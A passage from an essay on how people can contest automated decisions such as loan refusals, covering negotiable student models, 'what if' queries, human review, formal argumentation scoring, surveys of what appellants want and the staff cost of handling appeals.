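new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × x,

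where x is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A larger α makes older answers fade faster. The program tracked each child's own confidence with the same formula.

All the children could see both scores, but only one group could discuss them with a chatbot. At the start, the children and the program disagreed on an average of 3.9 of the six topics. The number fell by 3.2 in the group with the chatbot and by 1.5 in the other group.

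Kerly and Bull treated less disagreement between the children and the program as a sign that the children were judging themselves more accurately, which assumes the program was right. When a child and the program disagreed, the first option on the chatbot's menu was for the child to change her mind. A bank that measured its appeals this way would count it as a success whenever an applicant gave up. The program could also change its ratings. It raised its rating of one child's knowledge of evaporation from low to good after the child answered two more questions correctly.

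Showing both views may help even without a discussion. Al-Shanfari et al. (2020), in *Visualising alignment to support students*, found that students' performance improved when they could see their confidence beside their results, especially if they had been doing badly. But Thomson and Mitrovic, in *Preliminary Evaluation of a Negotiable Student Model in a Constraint-Based ITS*, note that developers had built very few negotiable models, and only in fairly simple systems. Students also gain little by exaggerating what they know, because the program will give them exercises that are too hard, whereas a borrower who exaggerates may get the loan.

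### Deciding again

Once the bank has confirmed the eleven years, it can't take them into account by running its model again, because the model has no input for them. The nurse could at least find out which entry led to the refusal. Huang and Grote propose letting people ask a model a limited number of "what if" questions. If she asked about having been in her job for longer, she would learn that her probability would rise from 72 to 80 percent. She would then know to argue about her employment rather than, say, her savings.

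Because she chooses the questions, the bank can't show her only the explanations that suit it. The number of questions has to be limited because someone who could ask an unlimited number might reconstruct the model or use it to infer private facts about other people. But the limit also makes it hard to choose what to ask. The German Credit records have 20 features, so changing each of them once would take 20 questions, and changing every pair would take another 190. Huang and Grote suggest publishing a summary of which features usually matter most, and having a case worker help her choose. They argue for the scheme with invented examples and have not tried it on applicants. They also accept that people who are already well off may be best able to use what they learn to game the system.

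A system could also replace the fixed list of entries with text that the person can edit. In 2022, Filip Radlinski and colleagues argued that recommendation systems should describe each user in ordinary language, for example as someone who likes slow crime dramas but dislikes violence. The user could read and edit this profile, and the recommendations would change to match. The paper outlines the research this would need but doesn't report an experiment. In 2023, Sheshera Mysore and colleagues built a system that recommends research papers from editable profiles, and found that people could improve their recommendations by editing their profiles.

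The nurse could add "eleven years of unbroken work" to such a profile. But loan applicants could lie to get money, an incentive that users of a film service don't have, because lying would get them worse films. Someone would therefore have to check each edit before the bank used it. The bank would also need a model that can reliably estimate how any sentence changes the probability of repayment, which is much harder than recommending a paper.

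A general language model may not be good at revising a score based on a person's account. *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (2025) reports that such models could estimate to some extent whether a student would succeed at the next task, but could not give stable estimates of all the student's skills. Fine-tuning did not solve the problem. *Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing* (2026) describes a test in which an open-source model's output barely changed when it was given different information about the student. Newer models may be more sensitive, and lending is a different task. Still, a bank that uses a chatbot to interview the nurse should keep the confirmed claims in a separate list rather than ask the chatbot for a new score at the end of the conversation.

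That leaves a human officer to consider unusual facts. Lyons and colleagues found that only a few submissions to the Australian consultation mentioned the drawbacks of human review, such as bias, delay and expense. They add that existing review procedures were designed to catch human errors and may not suit decisions made by software. They cite a suggestion that a trusted outside party review the decision with its own algorithm. A second algorithm could reveal that the first was erratic, but it would be no better able to use the nurse's letter if it worked from the same record.

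An officer may also just confirm whatever the model decided. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts* offers some reassurance about this.

The 2026 paper reports a randomised field experiment in selective college admissions, in which different models gave the same applicant noticeably different scores. Which score the reviewers saw made little difference to their decisions, apparently because they treated it as one consideration among many. But they had a whole application to read, while a loan officer with a refusal and a one-page letter has less information to weigh against the score. The bank could have her read the confirmed claims and write down a provisional view before she sees the model's recommendation.

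### A reply to each claim

Suppose the old hospital confirms the dates and the nurse's contract turns out to have no probation period. The officer's notes and replies might look like this:

| Claim | What the bank found | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven years without a break | Old hospital confirms the dates | Accepted, and outweighs the short time in the new job |
| Permanent contract | Contract has no probation period | Accepted, and removes the main remaining risk |
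| Moved for better pay | Not checked | Would not change the decision |
| Careful with money | No missed payments on file | Already counted in the score |
| Will repay | Cannot be checked | Noted, but the bank has to judge this from the other facts |

The bank would then approve the loan. If it refused, the same table would show her which line to dispute.

The danger at this step is that the reasons are made up after the decision. A language model can write a courteous reply to any letter, even if nobody considered its claims. One safeguard is to require the officer to enter her finding on each claim before she can record a decision, and to build the reply only from those entries.

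Formal argumentation goes further by calculating the decision from the same arguments that appear in the reply. Each argument has a starting strength between 0 and 1, and other arguments can support or attack it. In a method that Antonio Rago, Francesca Toni and colleagues published in 2016, the combined strength of several attackers a₁, a₂ and so on is

A = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…,

and the combined strength S of the supporters works the same way. An argument with starting strength v then ends up with

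v − v(A − S) if A ≥ S, or v + (1 − v)(S − A) if S > A.

In this example, the proposal to lend to the nurse starts with a score of 0.5, and the bank lends if the final score is above 0.5. Her other finances support the proposal with a strength of 0.5, and her short time in the job attacks it with a strength of 0.6. The attack is stronger by 0.1, so the final score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, and the bank refuses.

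Her letter adds the eleven years, with a strength of 0.8, as an attack on the argument about her short time in the job. That argument falls to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.12, and the proposal rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.38, or 0.69. If the bank then added an objection, with a strength of 0.5, that she might be on probation, the arguments against the proposal would combine to 0.56 and the proposal would fall to 0.47. She could see that the decision now depended on whether she was on probation, and could send her contract to prove the objection false.

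The weakness is that somebody has to choose the strengths. If the bank gave the eleven years a strength of 0.1 instead of 0.8, the proposal would reach only 0.48 and the refusal would stand. But the bank would have to put that figure in writing, where she or a regulator could challenge it.

Gabriel Freedman and colleagues tested a version of this in 2025 in which a language model supplies both the arguments and their strengths. In judging whether statements about general knowledge and medicine were true, it was about as accurate as other methods using the same models. The test involved no applicants and no disputes over real decisions, so it is unclear whether people like the nurse would find the arguments easy to follow or worth correcting.

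### What people want from an appeal

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to visitors. The interviews were about a system Amsterdam had planned for finding illegal holiday lets. Each participant read a fictional letter in which their own city accused them of an illegal let, warned of a penalty of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by telephone.

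All 21 participants first wanted to know why the system had picked them out. The researchers showed them a typical technical explanation, which listed features such as the street and the size of the home with a number for each, but it did not satisfy them. "Don't give me these numbers," said one, who wanted to know what he or she had done wrong. Participants generally preferred a human reviewer because they expected a person to cope with unusual cases and doubted that software could change the result. Many also wanted an independent third party who could ask questions for them.

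The participants faced no real penalty, and most had a technical, legal or business background. People who depend on a benefit might want different things or be less willing to argue. But another 2025 study, which examined review processes, found a similar preference for human reviewers who make a fresh decision and communicate directly.

Larger surveys have had mixed results. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, asked each of 777 people in the United States about one of four kinds of decision: mortgages, hiring, prison sentences or medical insurance. Participants significantly preferred human decision-makers in three of the four, and valued humans' ability to consider things that are hard to put into numbers. But Szafran and Bach (2024), in *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus*, mention a survey of 958 Dutch adults who on the whole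 expected AI to decide more fairly than people. In Szafran and Bach's own analysis of 3,697 written answers from a German panel, the human element was only one of four broad themes, alongside the data, the technology and its effects on society.

*Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) describes an experiment on loan decisions with 267 people. Explanations and a chance to appeal made the process seem fairer, but the experiment found no evidence that human oversight had an effect. A later study in the same dissertation did find that human involvement helped, but people's views also depended on who the decision-maker was, what kind of model it was and where the data came from. A bank should therefore not expect its process to seem much fairer just because it says a human was involved. The nurse would probably care more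 about whether that person had read her letter and could change the decision.

### Being heard without changing anything

People can feel better about a decision just because they had a say. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley showed this in 1990 with 179 undergraduates who had to meet a target for a task. Some gave their views before the experimenter set the target, some afterwards, and some had no chance to speak. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who never spoke did, even though the target was already fixed. A feeling of control explained only part of the effect.

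*Self Appraisal 'Voice' and Perceptions of Justice* (2003) describes two experiments in which people appraised their own written assignment after hearing that their views would have more or less influence on its evaluation. The more they appreciated having a say, the fairer they thought the process was.

A bank could exploit this by inviting letters, sending warm replies and never changing a decision. Its customer surveys would probably still improve, so satisfaction surveys can't show whether an appeal process works. The experiments with undergraduates don't show how long such goodwill lasts, though, and a borrower who has lost a home may be harder to placate than a student given a high target.

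The satisfaction still has some worth. If an officer really read the nurse's letter and could have approved the loan, the nurse would be right to think the bank had treated her better than if it had thrown the letter away. She would have been misled only if nothing she wrote could have changed the decision.

The bank can test whether its officers use what people tell them. It could invent some appeals in which one confirmed fact ought to reverse the refusal, and mix them with real ones. If officers reject these as often as appeals without such a fact, they are not using the information. The bank could also send in pairs of appeals that make the same claims, one in polished prose and one in clumsy prose, to see whether the writing affects the result. An outside auditor should run these tests, because the bank has little reason to look for failures that its customers haven't noticed.

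### The cost of answering

A staged process takes less staff time than a full review of every refusal. Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 applicants a year and 12 percent appeal. If staff spend ten minutes on each of the 1,200 appeals to confirm the list and match it to the record, that takes 200 hours. If a third of the appeals contain a claim that could change the result, and each of these takes another 45 minutes, that adds 300 hours. The total is 500 hours, whereas spending half an hour on every refusal would take 5,000.

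Most of this saving comes from people who don't appeal. If all 10,000 did, the same process would take about 4,200 hours. A manager with a budget for 500 hours therefore has a reason to keep the appeal form hard to find. The bank could weaken that incentive by basing the budget on the number of refusals instead of appeals.

It could also save time by changing the form when the same claim keeps coming up. If 150 of the 400 longer reviews concerned earlier jobs, asking every applicant for total years of employment might save nearly 140 hours a year. The officers could then spend more time on facts too rare to include on a form.
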